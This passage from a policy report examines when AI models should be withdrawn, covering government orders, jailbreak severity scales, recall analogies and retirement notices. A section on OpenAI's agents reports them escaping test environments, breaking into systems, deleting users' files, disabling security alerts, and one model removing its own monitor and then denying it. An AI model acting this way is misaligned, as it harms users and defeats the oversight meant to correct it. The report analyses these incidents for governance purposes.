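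| US "is informed" letter | The Commerce Department | An unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will use an item | No hearing |

Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, the authority first investigates the system. If the system breaks the Act, the authority tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't, the authority can itself ban the system from its national market or withdraw it. In 2026 the EU postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later. For now, national authorities therefore have fewer rules to enforce, although bans on certain practices already apply.

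Article 93 lets the Commission ask the maker of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A company that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also accept a company's promises to reduce a systemic risk and make them binding. This resembles the deal that ended the Fable 5 case, except that the law sets out the procedure in advance.

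European authorities can skip the 10 days in an emergency, so a company with a suspected cyberweapon might not get much more notice from them than Anthropic got from the US government, though it would still be entitled to exact reasons. Both articles are less likely to apply to a university lab, because the Act exempts models made solely for scientific research, but a lab that opens its demo to the public shouldn't count on that exemption.

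Governments can also act without the maker's cooperation, as Indonesia and Malaysia did when they blocked Grok. Public weights may also be harder to control by law. According to the Harvard Law Review, the US rules exempt widely disseminated software, and a lab that has published its weights has a stronger claim to this exemption than Anthropic, which kept its weights on its own servers.

### Whether governments should have this power

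The best argument for such a power is that a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own model, as experts objected when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Amodei had made the same argument in an essay published days before the shutdown. Rozenshtein recounts that Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a frontier model if outside testers found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. A government may also have intelligence that a company lacks, such as who has obtained access under a false name.

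A government may also need to act before it is certain, because a successful attack on a hospital or a bank can do lasting harm. In a Politico interview that IAPP cites, a White House official called the controls "a last resort", describing the position of someone who believed the danger was real and had failed to persuade the company.

But this shutdown also harmed safety. Mythos 5's partners were using it to repair software that other people depend on, and they lost access to it for two weeks. The think tank CEPA concludes that an order meant to stop attackers hurt defenders. Attackers could still use the weaker models, which, according to Anthropic's tests, had reproduced everything in Amazon's report. The government needed to weigh the flaws that defenders didn't repair against the attacks it hoped to prevent, but it has published nothing to show that it did.

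Secrecy makes such mistakes harder to find. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the order was not based on any formal test or agreed threshold, and that outsiders could not tell whether officials were worried about safety or trying to crush a company they disliked. Other developers could not tell from the order what they had to fix. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) accepts that the security concerns may have been real, but warns that even justified interventions can do harm when their standards are opaque or unpredictable.

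Officials can reasonably withhold a jailbreak method to avoid teaching it to attackers, but they can still share other evidence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that the Commerce Department could describe the threat, the steps that would remove it, and how likely other models are to have the same weakness. The department could also have released several models' scores on the same test, without the prompts. A judge or an outside tester with a security clearance could check the withheld details.

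The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. This seems better than an unlimited power or none. For example, an order could take effect at once but lapse after 14 days unless the department had published its grounds and a judge had accepted them. The June order would then have expired on 26 June, the day the government let the first partners back. Such a deadline would give officials time to stop a real emergency and a reason to finish their tests quickly.

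The administration has taken a different approach. It reportedly finished its framework for reviewing frontier models in early August but had not published it by 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions*. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay outside the voluntary scheme.

### How to answer a demand

Suppose an official phones the Heron lab at 4 p.m. on a Friday. The official says Heron can help people break into hospital computers and wants it offline by six. The lab has to find out quickly whether this is a request or an order, and whether the claim is true.

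Four members of the US House of Representatives, from both parties, sent the Commerce Department a letter with twelve questions about the Fable 5 order (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They wrote the questions to oversee the department, but a lab can adapt most of them.

1. Which law requires this, and who signed the order? The lab should ask for the answer in writing and send it to the university's lawyers the same hour.
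2. What exactly does the order cover? It may concern one function, one version or one group of users.
3. What is the evidence? The lab needs the prompts, the model's settings and the number of attempts, through a secure channel if necessary, so that it can reproduce the fault.
4. Who tested the model, and did they run the same test on other models that people can already use?
5. Would a smaller step be enough, such as blocking all questions about computer security?
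6. What would end the order, who decides, and by what date?
7. What may the lab tell its users?

The fifth question might have helped Anthropic most, if it had a chance to ask it before the letter arrived. Fable 5 already sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could perhaps have sent all cybersecurity requests there for a weekend while it examined Amazon's report. Most customers would have kept a working model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the fault or pause access. That may be untrue, given the earlier disputes about Mythos, but offering to redirect those requests would have disrupted service much less than 18 days offline. Once the letter arrived, limiting subjects could not satisfy the order, because it concerned users' nationality.

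The Heron lab shouldn't wait for all seven answers before acting. If the official's claim is credible and the harm would be permanent, the lab should block the function or close its free demo immediately. It can announce this as a pause while it checks a report, which doesn't concede that the claim is true. If the official sends no evidence by the following week and the lab can't reproduce the fault, it can reopen the demo, unless an order forbids it.

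A lab should take more time to answer a complaint like Blackburn's. It should reproduce the false statement, correct it if it can, and tell the senator what it found. It should also consider whether it would do the same for a nurse with the same complaint. A lab that would have ignored the nurse has been too careless about ordinary people. If it would have fixed the nurse's problem and kept the page open, it should probably do that for the senator.

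In either case, someone should record the time of every call, who was on it and what each person asked for. Anthropic and the administration still disagree about whether the company refused to fix the fault. An email after the first call, stating what Anthropic had understood and was willing to do, would have left much less to argue about.

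## Criteria for withdrawal that can be defended

The group that made a model has to explain why it took the model down or left it up, no matter who complained. The explanation is easier to defend if the group asks the same questions every time. Seven questions cover most of what mattered in the cases so far.

1. How severe is the harm, and can anyone undo it?
2. How often does it happen?
3. How much of it would happen anyway, through other tools?
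4. Can a restriction stop it in time?
5. Would withdrawal reduce it?
6. Who would lose what?
7. Has the release served its purpose?

Severity comes first because it determines how much evidence the group needs before acting. When the harm is permanent, as in the Grok case, a few reproducible examples are enough to justify switching a function off, and the group can work through the other questions while it is off. OpenAI adopted a similar default after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A university lab can't promise that anyone will read an alert within 30 minutes, but it can still pause a function whenever nobody can rule out a report of severe harm.

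How often a harm occurs matters most when a correction can repair it. People can tolerate a chatbot that gets one date in 10,000 wrong, but not one that gets a third wrong.

To judge how much harm would happen anyway, a group should ask what people would do without its model. Software for faking nude pictures existed long before Grok, but many people who tagged Grok's account to request them would probably not have bothered to use that software. When a model fails by accident, the group should compare its answer with the one the user would have got elsewhere. For example, a student who asks a different chatbot for references may get invented ones too.

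A restriction also has to work soon enough. If a filter takes three weeks to build, the function may have to stay off until the filter is ready.

Withdrawal often fails once people have downloaded the weights. Closing a public demo won't fix a model that only the lab's own staff use.

Adding up gains and losses can obscure who bears the losses. Heron's benefits go mostly to its users, who chose it, while a leaked address harms someone who may never have heard of Heron. Withdrawal also affects some users more than others. A student can open another chatbot within a minute, but a company that built a product on Heron's API may need a month to replace it.

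Purpose comes last because an unfinished study is a poor reason to keep a dangerous model running. A group can close a demo once it has learned what it wanted to know, even if the model never fails, as Anthropic did with Golden Gate Claude.

### Rules from AI security and medicine

After the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

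- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes someone beyond tools that are already widely available, including weaker models.
- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks it works for.
- Ease of weaponization is how little human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack. One that works on the first try scores high.
- Discoverability is how easily someone can obtain the technique.

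Assessing capability gain is similar to asking how much harm would happen anyway. The other three criteria help predict how often misuse will happen. A technique that anyone can find online, and that works on the first try for 20 kinds of attack, will probably cause more harm than one that takes an expert 50 attempts. A lab could make this estimate on the day it receives a report, when its logs may not yet contain any misuse.

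Anthropic also distinguishes between jailbreaks by what they unlock. As a safety margin, it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, and a minor jailbreak only gets answers to some of those. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. The number of known jailbreaks is a poor measure of danger, because a wider safety margin blocks more harmless requests and so creates more opportunities for minor jailbreaks.

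The scale assumes an attacker, so it doesn't suit every failure. Galactica, for example, invented references without anyone attacking it. The scale also leaves out the model's benefits, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how the four scores combine or when a company should withdraw a model. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, but a lab should act well before that point.

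Anthropic also had an interest in the design, because by its own tests the jailbreak that led to the Fable 5 shutdown would score low on capability gain. The criterion is still reasonable, but somebody outside the company should do the scoring.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts recalls into three classes, defined in its *Recalls Background and Definitions*. Class I covers products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm to health or death. Class II covers products that may cause temporary or medically reversible harm, or that have only a remote probability of causing serious harm. Class III covers products that are unlikely to cause harm. Under the regulation in FindLaw's *Health hazard evaluation and recall classification*, the agency chooses a class by considering how serious and how likely the hazard is, and its immediate and long-term consequences.

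A lab could use these classes to sort incoming reports in a few minutes. If Heron recommended a fatal drug dose, that would be Class I. Advice that makes someone sick for a day would be Class II, and Lucie's praise of cow's eggs Class III. The FDA's manual also defines a recall as a firm's "removal or correction" of a product, so repairing a product can count as recalling it. An AI company could likewise treat a repair as a serious response to a major fault.

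The FDA classifies recalls by hazard alone, without considering what patients would lose. This makes sense for a contaminated batch, since patients can take tablets from a clean one. But every copy of a model version has the same fault, so withdrawing it may leave users with nothing. The word "remote" is also difficult to apply, because a failure that is unlikely for any one user can still happen every week on a busy service. The lab should therefore classify the risk to everyone the service affects as well as to one user.

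Before a clinical trial starts, its organisers decide when to examine the results and what would justify stopping early, such as clear harm, clear benefit, or little chance of learning anything useful. An independent committee usually examines the data and recommends whether to continue. Under one well-known rule, the Haybittle–Peto boundary, stopping early for benefit requires a result that would occur less than once in 1,000 trials if the treatment had no effect. Many trials accept weaker evidence for stopping because of harm.

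A research group can copy the practice of setting rules in advance, the independent committee, and the lower bar for stopping because of harm. It can also copy the rule of stopping when nothing useful is being learned, which lets it end a demo that no longer serves its purpose.

But a clinical trial has a control group, which shows how many patients would have fallen ill anyway, while a lab with a public chatbot has to estimate how much harm would have occurred without it. Patients in a trial also agree to the risks, and doctors monitor their health. The women whose photographs Grok edited had not agreed to any risks, and a lab may never learn whether a student believed a chatbot's false answer.

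### A worked example

Suppose each conversation with Heron brings one unit of benefit, such as ten minutes of saved work. A serious failure does 500 units of harm, equivalent to losing about 83 hours of work. The lab estimates that 20 percent of these failures would happen anyway because users would get equally bad answers elsewhere. Each failure therefore adds 400 units of harm on average.

If *p* is the failure rate, the average conversation has a net benefit of 1 − 400*p*. This falls to zero when *p* is 0.25 percent, or one failure in 400 conversations, and above that rate Heron does more harm than good. The number of users does not affect this threshold, because ten times as many conversations bring ten times the benefit and ten times the harm. However, the lab has to act more urgently if the model is popular, because the harm accumulates faster.

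The lab could also block medical questions. Suppose this prevents 80 percent of the failures but removes 10 percent of the benefit. The average conversation is then worth 0.9 − 80*p*, where *p* is the failure rate before the block. This value is positive as long as *p* is below about 1.1 percent. Blocking medical questions is better than leaving Heron unchanged once *p* exceeds about 0.03 percent, or one failure in 3,200 conversations.

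| Failure rate before any block | Net benefit per 10,000 conversations, no block | Net benefit with the block | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | 9,600 | 8,920 | Leave Heron alone |
| 0.1 percent | 6,000 | 8,200 | Restrict |
| 0.5 percent | −10,000 | 5,000 | Restrict |
| 2 percent | −70,000 | −7,000 | Withdraw |

Withdrawal scores zero at every failure rate because it ends both the benefit and the added harm, so it is the best choice only when both other options score below zero. At failure rates from 0.25 to 1.1 percent, the unrestricted model does net harm but the restricted one is still worth running. A lab that considers only keeping or withdrawing the model would miss the option of restricting it.

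If the lab reads about 1,200 random conversations and finds no serious failure, the upper bound on the rate of serious failures is 0.25 percent by the rule of three, which would support leaving Heron up. Reading them takes about 40 hours. If the lab finds one failure, it needs about 1,900 conversations in total to reach the same bound.

Showing that Heron needs no restriction is much more work, because the lab would have to read about 9,600 clean conversations, which takes 320 hours. Restricting a model will often take less work than proving that it needs no restriction. If the lab restricts Heron, it should audit the restricted model too, because the filter may stop fewer failures than expected. The remaining failure rate has to be below 0.225 percent, which takes about 1,300 clean conversations to show.

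The figure of 500 units is a guess, and it strongly affects the result. If a failure could kill someone, the lab might rate the harm at 50,000 units. The threshold would then fall to one failure in 40,000 conversations, and the lab would have to read 120,000 conversations without finding a failure to support keeping the model up. No small lab can do this. For harms that severe, the lab should restrict the function by default and search specifically for dangerous answers.

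A real model also fails in several ways at once. The lab should multiply the rate of each kind of failure by the harm one such failure does and add up the results, because three faults that are each tolerable could together do more harm than the model does good.

### Rights and the sum of benefits

By this calculation, Heron could stay up despite a disturbing number of failures. At a rate of 0.2 percent, it has 40 serious failures a day in 20,000 conversations. Users gain 20,000 units and the failures add 16,000 units of harm, so leaving Heron up would be better than withdrawing it if no restriction were available. But suppose each failure reveals a home address, and one belongs to a woman hiding from a violent former partner. It is hard to believe that saving 20,000 people ten minutes each could make up for exposing her.

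The objection is right about faults the lab knows about. Once the lab has reproduced the leak, leaving it in place means knowingly exposing people who never agreed to the risk, so the lab should stop the leak however many users benefit. But the objection can't justify prohibiting every risk to someone's rights. Any chatbot trained on text from the web might reveal someone's address through a leak nobody has discovered yet, so prohibiting that risk would mean banning nearly all chatbots.

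A lab can weigh a model's total benefits against its total harms when the risks are ones it has looked for and not found, or when the harms fall on users who understood and accepted them. If the model reproducibly violates the rights of someone who doesn't use it, the lab should stop the violation however large the benefits are, usually by switching off the function that causes it.

The hardest case is when nobody can fix a fault without removing a function that other people badly need. Suppose a model finds security flaws in hospital software but sometimes reveals a patient's name. Withdrawing it protects patients' privacy but may leave them exposed to an attack on the hospital. The lab should make that decision with the hospital and someone who can speak for the patients.

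### Embarrassment and trust

When a chatbot answers a nonsensical math question as if it made sense, it mainly damages its maker's reputation. A group that counts its own embarrassment as harm could justify withdrawing almost any model, including one that many people find useful.

Trust is more serious because people act on it. If a university's chatbot invents medical references, patients may later ignore a reliable tool from the same university. But losing trust isn't always bad. If Lucie can't do arithmetic, people should trust its arithmetic less, and the jokes about it helped them do so. A group that cites loss of trust as a reason for withdrawal should be able to name who will stop trusting what, and what they will do differently as a result.

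Nobody has to run a free demo forever, and a team that feels humiliated may close one that nobody depends on. But it shouldn't claim that it did so to protect the public. A short statement such as "we were not proud of this model and have stopped hosting it" would be respectable.

### When every lab can blame the others

The allowance for harm that would happen anyway could excuse everyone at once. Suppose five labs run chatbots that give equally dangerous medical advice. If one lab withdraws its chatbot, its users move to the other four and get the same advice, so the lab can conclude that its own chatbot adds no harm. The other labs can conclude the same, and all five keep their chatbots running even though people would be safer if they all withdrew them.

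Competing models share faults. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat 12.6 percent of the time and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 7.8 percent. Either company could therefore cite the other's model as a reason to keep its own deployed. Anthropic's capability gain measure has the same weakness, since a jailbreak's score falls whenever another company releases a model with the same dangerous ability.

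One reply is to treat benefits in the same way. If users can get the harm elsewhere, they can probably get much of the benefit elsewhere too. Suppose 20 percent of Heron's benefit would also happen anyway. Each conversation then adds only 0.8 units, and the threshold falls from 0.25 to 0.2 percent, the same as with no allowance on either side. In the five-lab case, a lab that claims to add no harm has to admit that it adds hardly any benefit either.

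A lab can also calculate the threshold with and without the allowance for harm that would happen anyway. In the worked example, the allowance raises the threshold only from 0.2 to 0.25 percent. If the lab claimed that 95 percent of failures would happen anyway, the threshold would be 4 percent, twenty times the figure without the allowance. A lab that can defend its model only by pointing to other labs' failures should repair the model, and could ask the other labs to repair theirs.

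### Whether a release threshold still applies afterwards

Suppose the Heron lab has a rule against releasing any model that fails in more than 0.25 percent of conversations, and discovers after release that Heron fails in 0.3 percent. The lab could argue that the rule no longer applies because people now depend on Heron and would suffer without it. The opposing argument is that Heron's failures harm people just as much when the lab measures the rate after release. If the rule expired at release, labs would also have a reason to test less beforehand.

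OpenAI's 2025 safety framework requires sufficient safeguards before a model with dangerous capabilities is deployed, and commits the company to reassessing those safeguards if new evidence emerges. It leaves open whether the company must withdraw the model if the safeguards are then found insufficient.

The calculation can include the harm that switching causes. At a failure rate of 0.3 percent, Heron does 1.2 units of harm per conversation for one unit of benefit, which is a net loss of 4,000 units a day. If a sudden withdrawal would do 100,000 units of harm to the companies that use its API while they rebuild their products, continuing to run Heron would do that much net harm in 25 days. The companies' dependence on Heron could justify a few weeks' notice, or keeping the API open for them while the public demo closes, but not another year of operation.

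The threshold should still apply after release, but the lab should give users extra time to switch if the harm is reversible. If the harm is severe and permanent, the lab should restrict the model at once and help its customers afterwards.

### OpenAI's misbehaving agents

In 2026 OpenAI published a series of cases in which its AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, did things nobody had authorised. It kept its public models in service through the largest of these incidents and restricted its own training and testing instead.

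OpenAI set up a voluntary reporting framework in September and started with six cases (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). For example, during the training of one unreleased model, agents left notes 27 times telling themselves to disregard their normal constraints. By 16 October, the company had disclosed 19 incidents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one of them, a model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data.

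| Model | Who could use it | What it did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Model 1 | OpenAI only | Led the break-in at Hugging Face in July | Locked away its weights and stopped the tests |
| A model for long tasks | OpenAI staff | Got out of its test environment and posted results on GitHub | Paused access, added safeguards, then restored limited access |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The public | Took part in the break-in, and in a test spent cryptocurrency that wasn't OpenAI's | Left it in service and tightened controls on training and tests |
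| GPT-6 Astra | The public | Removed its own monitor during an internal coding job on 6 October, then denied it | Still its flagship model on 16 October |

GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part in the break-in than the internal model did. Its agents reproduced one method of attack and copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI states that the incident did not affect the availability of its products. However, the company paused a form of training for new models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

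The best argument for leaving the public models up is that withdrawing them would have prevented very little. Most of the incidents happened during training, testing or internal work, where the models often had fewer safeguards than in public use. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model attacks the computers around it, and found that attacks could become more than a hundred times rarer when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. OpenAI also said that separate incidents at outside testers, in which its models had reached the public internet, happened under conditions that "did not reflect ordinary deployment".

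A hundredfold drop is large, but the public uses the models far more than OpenAI's testers do. Suppose a model tries to attack something in one test out of 1,000 and in one public task out of 100,000. If people give it a million tasks a day, it will still try about ten times a day.

In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI also argues that real use reveals failures that no fixed set of tests can anticipate. As evidence, it describes how staff noticed its model for long tasks working around restrictions. The company paused the model and turned the failures into new tests. When it replayed some of the situations with new safeguards, the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. This is a good argument for a limited release with close monitoring. It is a weaker argument for keeping a model available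 to the public after a failure, because pausing a public model disrupts many more people and a missed failure can harm many more.

At least one reported failure happened in public use. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire databases without their consent, according to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). The entry is an AI-generated summary of press reports, so it is weak evidence of how many people lost data. According to the entry, OpenAI had warned of such risks beforehand, but a warning doesn't help much if the agent deletes a database before its owner notices.

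Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how common these failures are. In mid-October the company disclosed four incidents from June, three of which it had learned of only in August or September, so the count of 19 is a minimum. It also missed warnings before the Hugging Face break-in, including a 27 June alert that Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that existing US transparency laws would not cover such events and that voluntary disclosure has limits.

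The case for leaving the models up therefore depends heavily on whether monitoring works. OpenAI offers developers a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work. The agent also doesn't wait for the monitor's review, so a deletion could be complete before the monitor reacts. Fortune reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

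Agents have also switched monitoring off. On 3 October, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent disabled security alerts while repairing a testing system, after someone had told it not to send messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later, GPT-6 Astra removed its monitor. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for either case and had seen several others in which agents launched software with monitoring off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). A monitor that the model can remove shouldn't count as a restriction, so monitors need to run on a separate system that the agent can't access.

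Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing the model for long tasks and for describing the problem in detail. But he argues that the repairs reduce the number of incidents without changing the models' underlying tendency to break rules, when they can, to finish a task. If he is right, today's failure rate is a poor guide to how a more capable model with the same tendency would behave. That is a strong reason to hold back the next model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but a weaker reason to withdraw the current one, because its abilities are better known.

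On the available evidence, the criteria support restricting what the public agents can do. OpenAI could have made GPT-5.6 Sol ask for confirmation before deleting anything, or work on a copy of the user's files, while people continued to use it for writing and questions. If agents kept getting around those limits in public use, OpenAI should have switched off their access to other people's computers until it could show that the limits worked.

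### Past cases under the criteria

The table leaves out frequency because the groups published little about it. Only Meta seems to have audited a random sample of ordinary conversations and published the result, and it did so months after launch.

| Case and outcome | Severity, and whether anyone can undo it | Could a smaller step work in time? | Would withdrawal reduce the harm? | What the criteria support |
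|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, withdrawn | Public hate speech, partly reversible | Only for the dictated tweets | Yes | Withdrawal |
| Galactica demo, withdrawn | False science that is hard to spot | Partly, by checking references | Yes, for casual users | A pause to add checks |
| BlenderBot 3, left up | Offensive remarks, mostly easy to recognise | Yes, adults only and a clear warning | Yes, but research would lose data | Staying up, with an early audit |
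| Alpaca demo, withdrawn | Unclear | Not without more staff | Slightly, since others could copy it | Closing a demo the team couldn't maintain |
| Lucie website, withdrawn | Silly answers and wrong sums, reversible | Yes, a test with volunteers | Yes | A private test |
| GPT-4o update, rolled back | Possibly severe for vulnerable users | Yes, the previous version | Yes, but many users would lose a tool | Rollback |
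| Gemini's pictures of people, paused | Offensive errors, mostly reversible | Not until Google had a repair | Yes | A short pause of the function |
| Grok's photo edits, restricted in steps | Severe and permanent | Not reliably | Yes | Switching off the function at once |
| VibeVoice, partly removed | Unknown, possibly fraud | Not for existing copies | Slightly | Treating both models alike or explaining the difference |
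| WizardLM 2, deleted | Unknown | Not for existing copies | Slightly | Running the missing test and publishing it |
| GPT-4chan, blocked by its host | Harassment on a large scale | Yes, approved access from the start | Partly | Access for researchers only |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, deleted | Severe and permanent | Not for existing copies | Partly, for new users | Earlier withdrawal with a clear reason |
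| Fable 5, paused by government order | Disputed, possibly severe | Probably, by redirecting cybersecurity requests | Yes, but many users would lose a tool | Restriction while experts tested the claim |
| Gemma, removed from one website | A false accusation, partly reversible | Yes, a filter for accusations against named people | Only on that website | A filter in AI Studio and the API |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, left up | Lost files, sometimes permanent | Probably, by asking before deletion | Yes, for the deletions | Restricting what agents can change |

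Some of these judgements would change with better evidence. If Microsoft published examples of VibeVoice being used to rob people, the case for removing the smaller model too would be much stronger. If the jailbreak of Fable 5 had allowed attacks that no weaker model could carry out, an immediate pause would have been right.

What happened with Grok differs most from the criteria. X could have switched off its photo edits at once. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a similar case, though Runway had less control. It couldn't recall existing copies, but it could have stopped supplying new ones in December 2023, when it had good reason to believe the training data included images of abuse.

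Rolling back a model only restores the earlier version's failure rate, which may still be too high. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a forum post, argues that GPT-4o continued to encourage delusions and suicide after OpenAI had undone the update. The post, by its own account written "furiously over the course of an afternoon", is weak evidence of how often this happened. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have measured the earlier version's rate. After a rollback, a group should audit the old version as carefully as it would a new one.

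Meta released Galactica and BlenderBot 3 in the same year, and both embarrassed the company within days, but the criteria give a stronger case for withdrawing Galactica. Most people can recognise an antisemitic remark from a chatbot as offensive, whereas a student who reads an invented reference has no reason to doubt it. Meta also kept using conversations with BlenderBot 3 to train a better model. It could have made a similar case for keeping Galactica online if it had limited the demo to researchers, who could check the answers and report errors.

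## Carrying out a withdrawal and deciding whether to return

Switching off a model takes minutes, but the work that follows can take a month. The group has to preserve evidence, warn people, correct its documents and decide whether to bring the model back. These jobs are easy to neglect because public attention usually fades once the model is gone.

### Eight steps

| Step | When | Usual mistake | Sign of the mistake |
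|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Save the logs and the exact model version | First hour | Deleting a rented server along with its records | Nobody can reproduce the harmful answer a week later |
| 2. Stop or replace the service | First hour | Missing a route, or restoring an older version with the same fault | The model still answers requests after the closing time |
| 3. Post a dated notice | First hour | Writing "paused for now" and giving no reason | Reporters supply their own reasons |
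| 4. Tell hosts and dependent projects | First day | Not stating which versions have the fault | Maintainers write back to ask |
| 5. Correct the paper and the model card | First week | Leaving the old claims next to a dead link | New papers use the model without mentioning the withdrawal |
| 6. File any required incident report | By the legal deadline | Assuming that the rules cover only companies | The regulator learns of the incident from a newspaper |
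| 7. Publish an account of the cause | Within a month | Presenting a guess as a finding | The explanation changes when outsiders find new evidence |
| 8. Set conditions for return | Within a month | Choosing a condition that nobody can meet or test | Two members of the group disagree about whether a test result is a pass |

The group should save the exact version it deployed before shutting it down, because a shutdown can destroy evidence. That version includes the weights, the hidden instructions, the safety classifier, the settings and the versions of the supporting software. The group should also turn off any automatic deletion of logs. Neither step should delay an urgent shutdown. If copying the files would take an hour, the group can block the public address at once and leave the machine running while it copies them.

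Some of the evidence will be on other people's computers. If a clinic built its booking system on Heron, an invented chatbot, only the clinic knows what its patients saw. Reuel and colleagues list access to such downstream logs among the unsolved problems of AI governance, so when the lab tells the clinic about the fault, it should use the same message to ask the clinic to keep its records.

A model card is the page that describes what a model is for and where it fails. The group should announce the withdrawal at the top of the card and in the first sentence of the paper's abstract, since many readers read no further.

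The legal deadline for reporting a data breach may fall before some of the earlier steps are finished. European Union data protection law normally gives an organisation 72 hours to notify the authorities after it becomes aware of a breach of personal data. A university lab that spends its first week revising the paper before notifying them would miss this deadline.

It is acceptable for a research group to say at first that it doesn't yet know what caused the failure. Microsoft had to revise its first explanation of Tay's failure after only a day.

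### A notice for Heron

The notice should separate the trigger from the cause, because the group may need weeks to find the cause. The Heron lab could post this in July:

> **Heron is withdrawn (14 July, 5:30 p.m.).** This morning a journalist showed us that Heron can reproduce private home addresses. We repeated the test and got the same result. The addresses were in Heron's training data, and we do not yet know why our filter missed them. All versions have the fault. The head of the lab decided to withdraw Heron; no authority or funder asked us to act. We have closed the demo and the API and deleted the weights from our page, but about 3,000 people have downloaded copies that still work. We ask everyone who has a copy to delete it. The paper remains available, with a correction. By 11 August we will publish the cause and the tests that a new version must pass. We have not decided whether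 to build one. We ask readers to report leaked addresses to the contact on this page.

The lab should leave the withdrawal notice in place and add later news under new dates. The notice should have a plain tone, because some readers will have lost something they valued. OpenAI misjudged the tone in August 2025, when it had the outgoing GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the presentation of GPT-5. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* describes the eulogy as part of the controversy that followed.

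The tests for return need numerical thresholds. For example, the lab could require that a retrained Heron reveal no real address in 3,000 attempts to extract one, which by the rule of three puts the failure rate on such attempts below about 0.1 percent. Someone outside the lab should write the prompts so that the lab can't train Heron on them. The lab should also name the person who decides whether Heron returns, and set a date after which the withdrawal becomes permanent.

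### The Codex API and the research that depended on it

Giving users notice has few drawbacks when a model is being withdrawn only because it is old. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users of Codex, a model for writing computer code, only three days' notice that it would end support on 23 March. Codex had been in free beta since 2021, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*, and OpenAI told users to switch to GPT-3.5.

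Researchers couldn't simply switch to a newer model. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* explains that if the newer model gives a different result, a researcher can't tell whether the original paper was wrong or the models differ. It found 96 computer science papers on arXiv that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. The number of affected papers was probably higher, because this search missed papers published elsewhere and unfinished work, though some of the 96 may have mentioned Codex only for comparison.

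Developers also lost a model they had built on. In *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, Willison (2023) called the decision a "major strategic misstep" because it shook people's confidence in OpenAI just as they were gaining alternatives.

Within days, OpenAI partly reversed its decision to withdraw Codex. Sam Altman wrote, "We didn’t realize how much people liked this model", and promised to keep supporting it for researchers. Researchers had to apply through a form, however, and AI Snake Oil objected that OpenAI did not explain who counted as a researcher or how long access would last. A doctoral student halfway through an experiment needs to know both. OpenAI could have avoided most of the trouble by asking users before the announcement what they were using Codex for.

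OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to act faster. Preview models may get only two weeks. Codex was still in beta when OpenAI withdrew it with three days' notice, so a similar model today might get two weeks.

The company does not seem to apply the six-month rule to every model. On 14 October 2026 it announced that the API versions of GPT-4o would shut down on 14 January 2027, which is three months' notice for what looks like a generally available model.

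### GPT-4o and the people who missed it

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed most users' access to it. After protests, OpenAI brought it back within days as an option for paying users. From late September, however, ChatGPT could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation regardless of which one the user had chosen, so people who had asked for GPT-4o back didn't always get it.

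OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now offered the warmth and the help with creative work that people had missed, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure understates demand, because most ChatGPT users don't pay and so couldn't choose GPT-4o. OpenAI had reported 500 million weekly users the previous April, and 0.1 percent of that total is 500,000 people.

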